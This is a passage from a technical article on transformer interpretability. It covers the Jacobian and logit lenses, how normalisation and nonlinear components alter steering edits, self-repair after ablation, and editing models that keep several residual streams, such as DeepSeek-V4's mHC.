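Swapping states between prompts stopped working after layer 21 or 22. Replacing the state at "Russia" with one from a prompt about Japan changed the answer from "Moscow" to "Tokyo" at any layer up to 21, but had no effect from layer 22 on. By then, attention has carried the information about the country to later tokens. The edit still makes the same change to the country token's stream, but no later component uses it.

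The effect of a word's direction depends on the token as well as the layer. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model computes "Texas" at the token "Dallas". Swapping in another state's direction at that token produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. The Jacobian lens also detects "Texas" at the last token, from layer 23, but swapping there produced the new capital in at most 8% of pairs. In the Dallas example, swapping in "California" at the last token made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento", so the direction acted there as the answer rather than as a step toward it.

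The failures on antonyms and translation show a limit of the lens. Copying the whole state worked in at least 80% of cases, so the information was present, but swaps along either lens's directions almost always failed. Zahedi and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens ranks words with many dictionary senses poorly at their own tokens. Averaging over contexts would have this effect if the model uses different directions for "flat" as in a tyre and "flat" as in a home. Apart from a pilot on a smaller Gemma, the experiments cover one model, and they test only single-token words.

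### Doubts about the Jacobian lens

An independent attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage on GPT-2 failed. The logit lens ranked the model's own next word higher at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next word in Sonnet 4.5, but they consider this desirable because they want it to show intermediate concepts. On GPT-2, the Jacobian lens also did worse at every distance for words up to five tokens ahead, which is harder to dismiss because the lens includes effects on later tokens.

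The GPT-2 tests show that the lens isn't better for every purpose or every model, but neither one tested the main claim, which is about intermediate concepts. Ranking words is also an unreliable measure. When the tester deleted 99% of the entries in the Jacobian matrix, the lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, even though it produced only nine different top words over 60 prompts, all of them common filler.

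The lens also gives mostly noise in the first third of a network. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether these layers lack content the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to find it. The R-lens, a proposed repair, changes how the derivatives pass backward through the network, for example by treating each normalisation divisor as a constant, as in the toy calculation above. With the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", it found "Japan" at the token "sushi" in layer 2, whereas the Jacobian lens first found it in layer 14. In nearly all the models tested, removing the R-lens's directions also damaged the answers more than removing the Jacobian lens's. The R-lens was no better at finding concepts in the smallest models, but the results for larger ones suggest that some of the apparent emptiness of early layers comes from the Jacobian lens.

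Comparisons between lenses have a trap of their own. The Jacobian includes the shortcut, so every direction has the form

Jₗw = w + (Jₗ − I)w

and contains the word's output direction w whatever the later layers do. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* found a cosine of 0.509 between the lens directions of a trained model and those of an untrained one. After subtracting w from both, the cosine was 0.008. A high raw cosine between two models' lenses is therefore weak evidence that they have learned anything in common. This doesn't undermine the low cosine of 0.06 in Gemma, which means that at layer 8 the contribution of the later layers swamps the word's own direction.

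The two directions have a cosine of 0.06. Under the Jacobian lens's linear approximation, a small push along its own direction should therefore raise the word's score about 17 times (1/0.06) as much as an equally long push along the logit lens's direction. Yet at layer 8, pushing along the logit lens's direction works and pushing along the Jacobian lens's direction doesn't. One reason may be that these pushes are as long as the stream vector, which is far too large for a linear approximation. The Jacobian lens's direction might also raise other words' scores more than it raises the target word's.

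Another reason is that the average includes effects on later tokens, and a push at the last token has no later tokens to affect. A reviewer Anthropic invited to comment on the work notes that versions of the lens restricted to the same token do only slightly better than the logit lens in Gurnee and colleagues' tests. So the difference between the two lenses can't all be due to directions turning with depth, and part of it reflects what attention passes on to other tokens.

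### The effect of each layer separately

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed a Jacobian for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and a small Gemma 4. Each Jacobian is the sum of the identity, which comes from the shortcut, and a matrix R, which describes the layer's own response. In Llama, the size of R relative to the whole Jacobian falls from 0.963 in early layers to 0.518 in late ones. So when a small change enters an early layer, the layer's response is much larger than the change itself, which the shortcut carries forward, while in late layers the two are comparable. This is consistent with the logit lens working best in late layers.

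They also compared the 64 input directions to which a layer responds most strongly with the 64 directions in which those responses come out. The overlap would be 1 if the layer only stretched or shrank these directions, and about 0.016 by chance. In Llama it rises from 0.04 in an early layer to 0.70 in a late one, so early layers rotate the changes they amplify most into quite different directions. In OLMo, the overlap in the middle layers fell from 0.95 before training to 0.65 after, which suggests that a new network passes most directions on nearly unchanged and learns to rotate them.

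Multiplying all of Llama's layer Jacobians together gives a matrix with an effective rank of 6.7, out of a possible 4,096. Effective rank measures how evenly a matrix amplifies different directions, so Fernando and Guitchounts' conclusion that only about seven input directions survive to the end is too strong. If a network amplified one direction a hundredfold and passed the other 4,095 on at full strength, the effective rank would be only about 20. The low effective rank means that a few directions dominate the final change, but others may still get through.

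These Jacobians also leave out most of what attention does, because Fernando and Guitchounts passed each token's vector through a layer on its own, with no earlier tokens to attend to. Their results show how a layer transforms a change within one token, but they don't cover transfers between tokens like the one at layer 21 in Gemma.

The layers therefore share a coordinate system. Output directions added at layer 7 of Gemma could not have produced the intended words if the coordinates had changed between that layer and the last. A direction's meaning is more specific to the layer, because it depends on which later components read the direction and at which tokens. So a low cosine between a concept's directions at two layers is no evidence that those layers use different coordinates.

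## How normalisation and nonlinear readers change the effect of an edit

A vector added to the residual stream stays there, but every later component that reads the changed stream may write something different. In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt argues that researchers should therefore stop citing the transformer's architecture as a reason to trust steering vectors or the logit lens.

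### Is the stream linear in anything useful?

Hewitt accepts that a late stream vector is the sum of all earlier writes, each with a coefficient of one. He argues that this gives researchers very little, for four reasons:

- If a researcher adds v after layer q, a later stream vector is not the old one plus v, or plus any simple function of v. Every sublayer after q now computes a different write, mainly because of the nonlinear functions in the MLPs and the normalisation.
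- Any neural network has such a sum. Without shortcuts, each layer's activation is still a sum of all the layers' outputs so far, with a coefficient of one for the latest and zero for the rest.
- An MLP starts by multiplying its input by a matrix, but a function that starts with a linear step can be as nonlinear as any other.
- An MLP's write isn't even linear in its neuron activations, because a normalisation follows the output matrix.

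Hewitt's last point is wrong for plain pre-norm models. His formula normalises the MLP's output, as Gemma 4 and OLMo 2 do, but a plain pre-norm model normalises only the MLP's input. The vector its MLP adds to the stream is therefore exactly linear in the neuron activations, so the immediate effect of editing a neuron's output row is easy to calculate. His other points still hold because the activations are nonlinear functions of the stream in both designs.

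The comparison with networks that lack shortcuts is formally correct, but it hides a difference. Let Δwₖ be the change that an edit v causes in the k-th later write. With shortcuts, the later stream vector h becomes

h′ = h + v + Σₖ Δwₖ

Without skip connections, the added vector v is missing from the equation, and only the change in the last layer's output remains. Skip connections therefore let researchers split an edit's effect into v, which they know in advance, and the changes in later layers' outputs, which they have to measure. They also give researchers a definite place to edit, because replacing a unit's write is the same as adding a known vector where that unit writes. The split is exact for edits of any size, but it doesn't predict the result, because the later changes can be larger than v and can point in the opposite direction.

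*Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the sum would be much more useful if the sublayers were linear. A residual network with L linear blocks is exactly a sum of 2ᴸ separate paths from input to output, one for each choice of blocks to pass through. For nonlinear blocks, the paper uses truncated Taylor expansions around chosen points and keeps an explicit remainder. The logit lens is a special case of this method. The remainder was often small in the paper's experiments, but adding higher-order terms doesn't generally make it vanish.

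Hewitt allows that additive edits often work, and suggests that residual connections may make it easier for a network to learn functions for which such edits work. Whether an edit works in practice therefore depends on how later components respond to it. For normalisation, we can calculate that response by hand.

### What a normalised reader receives

The table shows what happens when we add different vectors to the toy stream just before the MLP.

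| Added to (4, 4) | New stream | MLP reads | Neuron's activation | Final stream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | (4, 4) | (1, 1) | 2 | (8, 2) |
| (4, 0) | (8, 4) | (1.26, 0.63) | 1.90 | (11.79, 2.10) |
| (8, 0) | (12, 4) | (1.34, 0.45) | 1.79 | (15.58, 2.21) |
| (4, 4) | (8, 8) | (1, 1) | 2 | (12, 6) |

Adding (4, 0) leaves the second coordinate at 4, but normalisation reduces the value the MLP reads from 1 to 0.63. Strengthening one direction therefore weakens all the others for every reader. Larger edits also have diminishing effects. Doubling this one raises the MLP's reading of the first coordinate only from 1.26 to 1.34, and no edit along this axis can raise it above √2, or about 1.41.

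The neuron's activation falls even though the edit points partly along its read weights, (1, 1). The original stream pointed exactly along (1, 1), so any edit in another direction turns the stream away from that direction. A positive dot product between an edit and a neuron's read weights therefore doesn't guarantee that the neuron becomes more active.

The first-order formula for models that normalise a sublayer's output also applies here, with the stream in place of that output. To first order, then, the part of a small edit that points along the stream has no effect on the reading. The formula overestimates the change from the larger edit (4, 0), predicting a reading of (1.5, 0.5) when the true reading is (1.26, 0.63).

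The edit (4, 4) points in the same direction as the stream, so the MLP still receives (1, 1) after normalisation. The edit nevertheless changes the direction of the final stream, because the neuron adds the same (4, −2) to a vector twice as long. In a plain pre-norm model, normalisation removes the stream's length from every sublayer's input, but a given write changes the direction of a longer stream less.

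### Stream length and edit size

The stream's squared length after a write w is

||z + w||² = ||z||² + 2 z·w + ||w||²

If the writes are perpendicular to the stream and equally long, the stream's length grows with the square root of depth, which agrees with Xiong and colleagues' result for untrained models. Writes that point partly along the stream make it grow faster. According to *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), growth can be roughly linear early in training, when many writes point in about the same direction as the embedding. In its experiments, standard streams became up to 120 times as long as those in a network redesigned to control their length.

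In trained models, the norm of the residual stream can grow exponentially with depth. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports a rate of about 4.5% per layer in GPT-2 XL, or roughly a factor of eight over 48 layers. This may be because exactly cancelling an old feature is hard, while outweighing it with slightly larger new writes is easy.

An edit's length therefore means little unless we also know the stream's length. At 4.5% growth per layer, a vector half as long as the stream at layer 6 is only about 11% as long as the stream at layer 40, so using the same steering strength at both layers makes two different interventions. Adding the vector at layer 6 rather than layer 40 gives the layers in between more opportunity to respond to it. It doesn't make the vector larger relative to the stream for a reader at layer 40, because the stream grows in the meantime.

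Some designers now limit the stream's growth. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that divides the sum of the first n sublayer writes by √n. RMSNorm ignores overall scale, so this hardly changes what the sublayers read. Because the divisor is the same for every token, researchers can still write the stream as a sum with known coefficients. But an added vector shrinks with depth. One added after sublayer 10 would have half its original length after sublayer 40, although its share of the stream would be the same as without the rescaling.

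### Turning the stream and stretching it

If readers receive only the stream's direction, turning it should matter more than stretching it. Vardhan and Sai Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, tested this in Pythia models by changing either the angle or the length of hidden states, moving them the same distance in each case. Changing the angle raised the loss by up to 42.9 times as much. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) likewise found that rotating one component of the stream was far more disruptive than shrinking it. But length still matters, even though no sublayer reads it directly. In Vardhan and Sai Teja's tests, changing the length lowered accuracy on subject–verb agreement by 20.4%, compared with 1.6% for changing the angle.

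Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two in steering. Ordinary steering adds a vector, which changes both angle and length. They instead set the steered state to

z′ = β ||z|| ( γs + √(1 − γ²) u )

where s is the steering direction and u is the direction of the rest of the state. The number γ sets the cosine with s, and β sets the length, so that β = 1 preserves it. They tested seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, steering each at one layer three quarters of the way up.

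Linear classifiers for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity did about as well on normalised states as on the original ones, and hardly better than chance when given only the states' lengths. But length did affect the fluency of the models' output. At γ = 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while the measures of the target behaviour changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

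Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector has more capacity for other information. In a plain pre-norm model this can't be true of the next sublayer, which receives the same normalised input whatever β is. A likelier explanation is that turning the state at constant length weakens the context to which later layers add their writes. If a state starts with no component along s, turning it to γ = 0.7 at constant length shrinks the rest of the state to 71% of its size. Plain addition keeps the rest at full size and makes the whole state 40% longer, and it did produce lower perplexity at the same angle. This explanation fits less well with Aparin and Gaintseva's finding that, when they added a vector of fixed strength at every token, restoring the original length afterwards made little difference.

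The model's own writes can be split in a similar way. He, Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, divided each write into parts parallel and perpendicular to the incoming stream, and scaled them separately in every layer of Qwen3-1.7B. Removing the perpendicular part raised perplexity by tens of thousands when done to the attention writes and by millions when done to the MLP writes. We should expect a collapse for attention, because without the perpendicular part it can only stretch or shrink a token's stream and can't turn it according to what other tokens contain.

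More informatively, even small changes to the perpendicular part did damage. Removing the parallel part of the attention writes, by contrast, lowered average accuracy on seven tasks only from 61.6% to 59.2%. Models trained without this part from the start did slightly better than ordinary ones, by 0.3 percentage points with 1.4 billion parameters and 0.7 with 2.7 billion. The MLP's parallel part mattered more, and perplexity rose rapidly when He and colleagues amplified or reversed it.

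They also examined two kinds of weight change, quantisation and pruning, in Qwen3-4B. Ranking four compression settings by their errors perpendicular to the original attention writes matched their order of quality, but ranking them by their errors parallel to those writes did not. Because these directions are relative to the write and not to the stream, the stream's normalisation doesn't directly explain the result.

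### Direct and indirect effects

An edit has a direct effect on the output, which travels along the shortcut, and an indirect effect through the later writes it changes. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, separate them for small edits. If Jₖ is the matrix of derivatives of the k-th later sublayer's write, the final stream changes by approximately

δ (I + J₁)(I + J₂) … (I + Jₙ)

Multiplying this out gives the direct effect, δ, plus a term for every path through one or more later sublayers. The logit lens keeps only δ, while Query Lens keeps all the terms and then applies the unembedding.

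Lee and colleagues tested this on sparse-autoencoder features in four small models. They steered with each feature, recorded the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's ranking, and counted how many of these each method had predicted.

| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Query Lens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 12.6% | 12.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 6.1% | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
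| Qwen 3 1.7B | 8.3% | 8.1% | 9.4% |

Including indirect effects helped in every model, and the relative gain was largest for features far from the output, where more sublayers can respond. But Query Lens missed about 85% or more of the promoted tokens. Derivatives taken at one point evidently predict the effects of real steering poorly, which supports Hewitt's objection. Query Lens was better at predicting which input tokens activate a feature. In GPT-2 small it found 39.3% of them, compared with 11.7% for the better of two logit lens versions.

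Lee and colleagues also propose that each layer reads features through its own low-dimensional subspace. They fitted low-rank maps from features to the responses of later layers in GPT-2 small, and found that maps to the same layer overlapped much more than maps to different layers. But the overlap they describe is between the subspaces containing the responses, so it shows that each layer responds in characteristic directions but not which directions it reads.

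Indirect effects often work against the direct one. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* finds that in five of seven model families, the combined writes of neighbouring layers have an average cosine of about −0.2, so each layer partly undoes what the one before it wrote. In a causal test that scaled a layer's write between zero and double its normal size, the next layer's opposition grew nearly linearly with the size of the write. The next layer reversed some directions almost completely and strengthened others.

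The correction weakens once a write is more than twice its normal size, which might explain why steering often requires very large vectors. The paper doesn't test that explanation, and GPT-2, where steering also works, shows no such correction. When the write was removed, the next layer in some cases wrote in its direction instead of against it, partly replacing what was missing.

### Self-repair

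Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that removing one attention layer causes another to compensate, and that late MLP layers normally push down the most likely token. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text. They define it as

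self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's score, but ablating the head lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

Some of this happens without any head or neuron responding. Suppose a word's score in the toy model is the first coordinate of the final stream after normalisation. The final stream (8, 2) has a root mean square of 5.83, so the score is 1.37, and the neuron's write of (4, −2) contributes 4/5.83 = 0.69 of it. If we remove that write, the stream becomes (4, 4) and the score falls to 1, a drop of 0.37 rather than 0.69. No component comes after the neuron, so the difference is due entirely to the divisor, which fell from 5.83 to 4 and so scaled up the rest of the stream.

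With S and S′ for the divisor before and after an ablation, and ΔD for the change in the component's direct effect, Rushing and Nanda derive

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) · score + (S/S′) · ΔD

for a component with nothing but the final normalisation after it. In one head of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the divisor fell on 91% of tokens when they replaced the head's output with one from unrelated text. It fell on 99% when they used the average output and on all of them when they used zero. They estimate that this effect restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. That figure is rough, as they say themselves. They limited each token's share to between 0 and 100%, and discarding negative values in this way can raise the average.

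Neurons also contribute to self-repair. If a neuron normally cancels 70% of what a head adds to a score, removing the head also removes the cancellation, and the score falls by only 30% of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of the repair, but that these neurons differ from prompt to prompt. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

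Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, disagree. They argue that later units oppose a signal all the time, and that ablation only takes away what they were opposing. To test this, they varied a signal gradually instead of deleting it. Four models had to judge whether statements were true, and in each model one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons' activations between their values for a true statement (λ = 1) and for its false counterpart (λ = −1), or the reverse. They then fitted each later unit's contribution to the correct answer with a straight line:

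E(λ) = own + γλ

A negative γ means that the unit opposes the signal more as the signal gets stronger. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the results at two other values with R² between 0.65 and 0.91. In Gemma 2 9B, one neuron lowered the margin of the correct answer by 2.1 in the original model and raised it by 3.9 when the signal was strongly reversed.

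This is good evidence that much apparent repair is a normal response to a weaker signal. The straight line itself is less impressive, because most smooth responses look nearly straight over a short range. The responses measured here level off outside the natural range. The share of negative slopes is not a general figure, since Ahmad and colleagues considered only units that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity.

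The weights also partly predict the sizes of the slopes, which had a rank correlation of 0.73 with how closely the first neurons' write directions matched the later units' read weights. The shared coordinates therefore help to predict indirect effects. However, the match does not indicate a slope's sign, and it correlated about as well with a unit's effect in the unedited model.

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the change to normalisation, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures measure different things and come from different interventions. Changing one or two neurons within their usual range probably alters the residual stream's norm much less than replacing a whole head's output on the tokens where it matters most.

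The evidence from larger ablations is more mixed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) set the outputs of ten heads in GPT-2 XL to zero and measured 0.97 logits (units of score) of repair. Heads that had been suppressing the answer supplied 0.32 by suppressing it less, other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51, and the final normalisation supplied the remaining 0.14. The 0.51 is a net figure for all the other heads and MLPs, some of which may also have been opposing the signal, so the result doesn't rule out Ahmad and colleagues' explanation.

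Whatever the mechanism, self-repair makes single ablations unreliable. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone hardly distinguished the backups from other heads, scoring 0.60 where chance is 0.5. After the three main heads had been removed, the same kind of measurement scored 0.94.

### Freezing the nonlinear parts

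Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing the normalisation divisors during an ablation, or at least avoiding zero ablation, which changes the stream's length most. With the divisor frozen at 5.83, removing the toy neuron's write lowers the score by 0.69, the neuron's full contribution in the original run. In a real model without that write, the divisor would be recomputed and the score would fall by only 0.37, so the frozen result does not predict how an edited model will behave.

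*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) freezes much more. It fixes every normalisation divisor, all the attention proportions and the nonlinear part of every MLP gate at their values for one input. The output is then a sum of the input embeddings, each multiplied by its own matrix. This sum reproduces the model's final vector with a relative error of about one in a million. Golden applies the method to models with up to 70 billion parameters.

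Golden states that his matrices work only at the exact input for which he computed them, although "locally linear" usually means that a function is nearly linear in a neighbourhood of a point. The toy neuron shows why, since its activation is the sum of the two stream coordinates divided by the stream's root mean square.

| | Activation at (4, 4) | Activation at (5, 4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real neuron | 2 | 1.99 |
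| Divisor frozen at 4 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Ordinary first-order approximation at (4, 4) | 2 | 2 |

The frozen version is exact at (4, 4) but wrongly predicts that adding (1, 0) will raise the activation from 2 to 2.25. The ordinary derivative correctly predicts almost no change. But multiplying that derivative by the stream vector gives 0, not 2, so we can't use it to divide the activation into contributions. The R-lens also treats the divisors as constants, so it has the same limitation as the frozen version when predicting the effects of small edits.

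It is also easy for a linear map to reproduce one output exactly, since for any nonzero input vector and any output, some matrix maps one to the other. Golden's matrices are interesting because they come from the model's own weights, gates and attention proportions. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", their main output directions correspond to words about bridges and local geography, including the Golden Gate Bridge. The matrices can show what the input contributed to a prediction, but they hold the gates and attention proportions fixed. An edit may change these, so a researcher who wants to know its effect still has to run the edited model.

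## Transformers that keep more than one stream

In a plain pre-norm model, each token has one stream, and its old value carries over to the next sublayer unchanged. Several of the largest open models released in 2026 work differently. DeepSeek-V4 keeps four streams per token and mixes them at every sublayer. Kimi K3 stores earlier outputs and combines them afresh for each sublayer, instead of keeping a single running sum from bottom to top.

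### Hyper-connections

Zhu and colleagues introduced hyper-connections in 2024. The model keeps n streams for each token, which we can stack as the rows of a matrix X with d columns. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, write the update at each sublayer as

X′ = H_res X + H_postᵀ F(H_pre X)

where F normalises its input and then applies the attention or MLP block. The other matrices are tiny:

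- H_pre is a row of n numbers. It combines the streams into one vector of the usual width d, which the sublayer reads.
- H_post is another row of n numbers, and sets how much of the sublayer's write goes into each stream.
- H_res is an n × n matrix that mixes the old streams with one another.

The model computes all three from the current streams, so they differ from token to token. With one stream and all three set to 1, the formula is the ordinary pre-norm update.

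Suppose the toy model has two streams that both start as copies of the embedding (3, 1). At both sublayers, let H_pre be (0.5, 0.5) and let H_res keep three quarters of each stream and take one quarter from the other. The head writes (1, 3) as before, and H_post adds it to the streams with weights 1.5 and 0.5. For the neuron's output, the H_post weights are 0.5 and 1.5.

| | Stream 1 | Stream 2 | Average |
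| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| After the head's write | (4.5, 5.5) | (3.5, 2.5) | (4, 4) |
| After mixing | (4.25, 4.75) | (3.75, 3.25) | (4, 4) |
| After the neuron's write | (6.25, 3.75) | (9.75, 0.25) | (8, 2) |

The neuron reads the average of the streams before mixing, (4, 4), so its activation is 2 and its write is (4, −2), as in the ordinary toy model. This write is added to both streams in the same direction but at different strengths.

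All the streams use the same axes. The three matrices multiply X from the left, so they combine whole vectors without mixing their coordinates. We can rotate the model if we apply the same rotation Q to every stream, because H(XQ) = (HX)Q. The weights that compute the mixing coefficients can absorb the rotation too. Rotating only one stream would not work, because each read adds the streams together.

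### Why the mixing matrix is doubly stochastic

When Xie and colleagues unroll the update over many sublayers, the result is still a sum of the initial state and all the writes, but each write is multiplied by every later H_res. Repeated multiplication by unconstrained matrices can make a signal explode or vanish. In a 27-billion-parameter model with plain hyper-connections, the worst-case amplification peaked at around 3,000, and the loss jumped at about step 12,000.

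DeepSeek's manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) make H_res doubly stochastic, meaning that its entries are never negative and every row and column sums to 1. The product of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, and no such matrix can increase the norm of the combined state, so the mixing cannot amplify the state at any depth. Fixing H_res to the identity would also prevent amplification, but the streams could then not exchange anything on the residual path. mHC computes the matrix with the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, which makes all entries positive and then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times.

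The constraint is meant to stabilize training, but it also helps anyone who wants to edit the model. Because the rows sum to 1, a vector added equally to every stream passes through the mixing unchanged. The columns also sum to 1, so mixing redistributes what is in each stream without changing the total across streams. The average of the streams is therefore a running sum, as in an ordinary residual stream, except that each write is weighted by an amount that depends on the token.

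This holds only approximately, because 20 rounds of rescaling leave the column sums slightly off. Over many sublayers, the worst-case gain in Xie and colleagues' model reached about 1.6. Sublayers also don't generally read the average, because H_pre can weight some streams more heavily than others.

DeepSeek-V4 uses mHC, according to the model card for V4-Pro and V4-Flash, released on 24 April 2026 (DeepSeek, 2026). The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), reports four streams and 20 Sinkhorn–Knopp rounds for both models. V4-Flash has 43 layers and a width of 4,096, so each token carries four vectors of 4,096 numbers. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, the model copies the embedding into all four streams before the first layer. After the last layer, he writes, a separate learned mapping combines the streams into one vector for the final normalisation and the unembedding.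 *Motif 3* (2026) describes another four-stream model, which uses a modified form of mHC.

### Where to add a vector

Adding a steering vector to a model with several streams requires choosing which streams receive it, as well as a layer and a token. The table lists four edits to the toy model, all made when the head writes. The last column shows how each edit would change the input of a later sublayer that reads the two streams with weights 0.9 and 0.1, assuming the mixing coefficients stay fixed and ignoring any change in what the neuron writes.

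| Edit | In stream 1 after mixing | In stream 2 after mixing | Change in the later read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add (4, 0) to stream 1 | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | (2.8, 0) |
| Add (4, 0) to stream 2 | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (1.2, 0) |
| Add (2, 0) to each stream | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Add (2, 0) to the head's write | (2.5, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (2.4, 0) |

The next mixing step carries part of a vector added to one stream into the other. All four edits add (4, 0) in total and point in the same direction, so they would be the same intervention in a single-stream model. Here, their effects on this reader differ by more than a factor of two.

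Adding the same vector to every stream is the nearest equivalent of ordinary steering, since mixing cannot redirect it. To reproduce a change of δ in a component's write, a researcher instead has to add H_postᵀδ, a different multiple of δ for each stream. This reproduces the change exactly because the model computes H_post from the streams that enter the sublayer, not from the sublayer's output.

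A write is therefore still a vector of the model's width and still enters by addition, and the writes of heads and neurons within a sublayer still add up. But the path from a write to later sublayers is no longer fixed, because the edited streams determine the next mixing coefficients. An edit can thus alter how strongly later sublayers read everything else. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash weakens this dependence a little. According to Raschka, each of its sublayers combines the streams with weights that the preceding sublayer already computed, so changing one sublayer's write cannot change the H_pre of the next.

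In these transformers, the weights that compute H_pre, H_post and H_res belong to a whole sublayer, not to any single head or neuron, much like the router in a mixture-of-experts layer. If fine-tuning changed where a sublayer writes but not what it writes, a weight edit that swapped single heads and neurons between the original and fine-tuned models would miss the change.

### How much mixing a trained model does

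Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, measured the read and write coefficients in DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 512 stretches of web text. The effective number of streams, which is 1 when one stream gets all the weight and 4 when all four get equal weight, averaged 2.0 for reads and 1.8 for writes. The stream with the largest read weight varied with depth. It was stream 0 or 1 at 32 of the 44 sublayers in the first half of the network, and stream 2 or 3 at 36 of the 42 in the second half. At 38% of sublayers, the main stream for writing differed from the main stream for reading, so a researcher can't assume that the same stream is the right place to intervene on both.

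The streams start out identical, but after the first layer the average cosine between them is 0.40. Zhao and colleagues' averages imply that a mixing step moves about 9% of each stream into the others in layers 0–21 and about 2% in layers 22–42. The researchers then changed the mixing matrices without retraining.

| Change to H_res | Increase in perplexity |
| --- | --- |
| Identity in layers 22–42 | 1.9% |
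| Identity in layers 0–21 | 41.4% |
| Identity everywhere | 42.3% |
| Each matrix in layers 0–21 fixed at its average over tokens | 0.2% |

The last row is the most useful for interpretability. Early mixing matters a great deal but hardly needs to vary between tokens, so researchers can often treat it as a known constant. This result doesn't extend to H_pre and H_post, which Zhao and colleagues did not fix in this way. A strong edit could also push the mixing outside its usual range.

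The late layers mix the streams more than their near-identity matrices suggest. Each sublayer leaks only 2%, but those layers contain 42 sublayers. If the leaks compound evenly, only about half of a vector added to one stream at layer 22 would remain in that stream at the end.

Smaller models use their streams differently. In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) trained four-stream models and found that one stream came to dominate reading, writing and the interpretable features. They attribute this partly to symmetry, since the streams begin as exact copies and renumbering them, along with their coefficients, does not change what the model computes. Scaling the copies slightly differently at the start reduced the imbalance and improved perplexity. Because of the symmetry, stream 2 in one model also has no particular relation to stream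 2 in another, unless one model was fine-tuned from the other.

Some designers have dropped the mixing. Zhao and colleagues note that Tencent's Hy4-preview has four streams with H_res fixed to the identity, and that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses Alibaba's Gated Residual, which has four branches. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) points out that each branch then only accumulates past outputs, so whatever a block reads can be split exactly into contributions from earlier blocks. A vector added to one branch stays there at full size. The weights and normalisation a block uses to read the branches still depend on the token, but this is the easiest multi-stream design to edit.

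### Removing streams and putting them back

If two streams held the same information, it would hardly matter which one a researcher edited. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, tested this on a four-stream mHC model with 781 million parameters, which they trained and released for the purpose. At one layer at a time, they set two streams to zero for every token. They then restored one of the two from a normal run. Throughout, they froze the mixing matrices at their values from the normal run, so that removing a stream could not reroute the others. They measured the damage as the KL divergence between the model's normal and altered predictions, which is zero if the two are the same, and defined

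recovery = 1 − KL(one stream restored) / KL(both streams at zero)

The table gives the average recovery over layers.

| Streams set to zero | Recovery from restoring the first | Recovery from restoring the second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 1 | 84% | 59% |
| 0 and 2 | 81% | 75% |
| 0 and 3 | 71% | 66% |
| 1 and 2 | 58% | 81% |
| 1 and 3 | 67% | 82% |
| 2 and 3 | 73% | 72% |

In the middle layers, the streams fell into two groups with similar representations. Streams 1 and 3 were also fairly similar, yet restoring stream 3 helped by 16 percentage points more than restoring stream 1. Peng and colleagues conclude that similar streams are not necessarily interchangeable. This is less surprising given that their similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, ignores rotations. Two streams can score high while holding the same information along different directions, and a later component that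 reads one fixed direction would respond to them differently.

They also take the high recovery from restoring either stream 0 or stream 2 as a sign that the two are redundant, but this inference is weaker. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the scores. If two streams pushed the scores equally far in the same direction, removing both would cause four times the KL divergence of removing one, and restoring either would give 75% recovery even without redundancy. Zeroing a stream also removes its constant part, which later layers have adapted to.

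Activation patching, which copied one stream at one layer from a run on a slightly different prompt, gave compatible results. Streams 0 and 2 affected the predictions more than 1 and 3, and stream 2 kept its influence well into the middle layers. The model is weak and passed a check of factual knowledge on only 65 of 21,919 prompts, so Peng and colleagues measured shifts in its predictions instead of correct answers.

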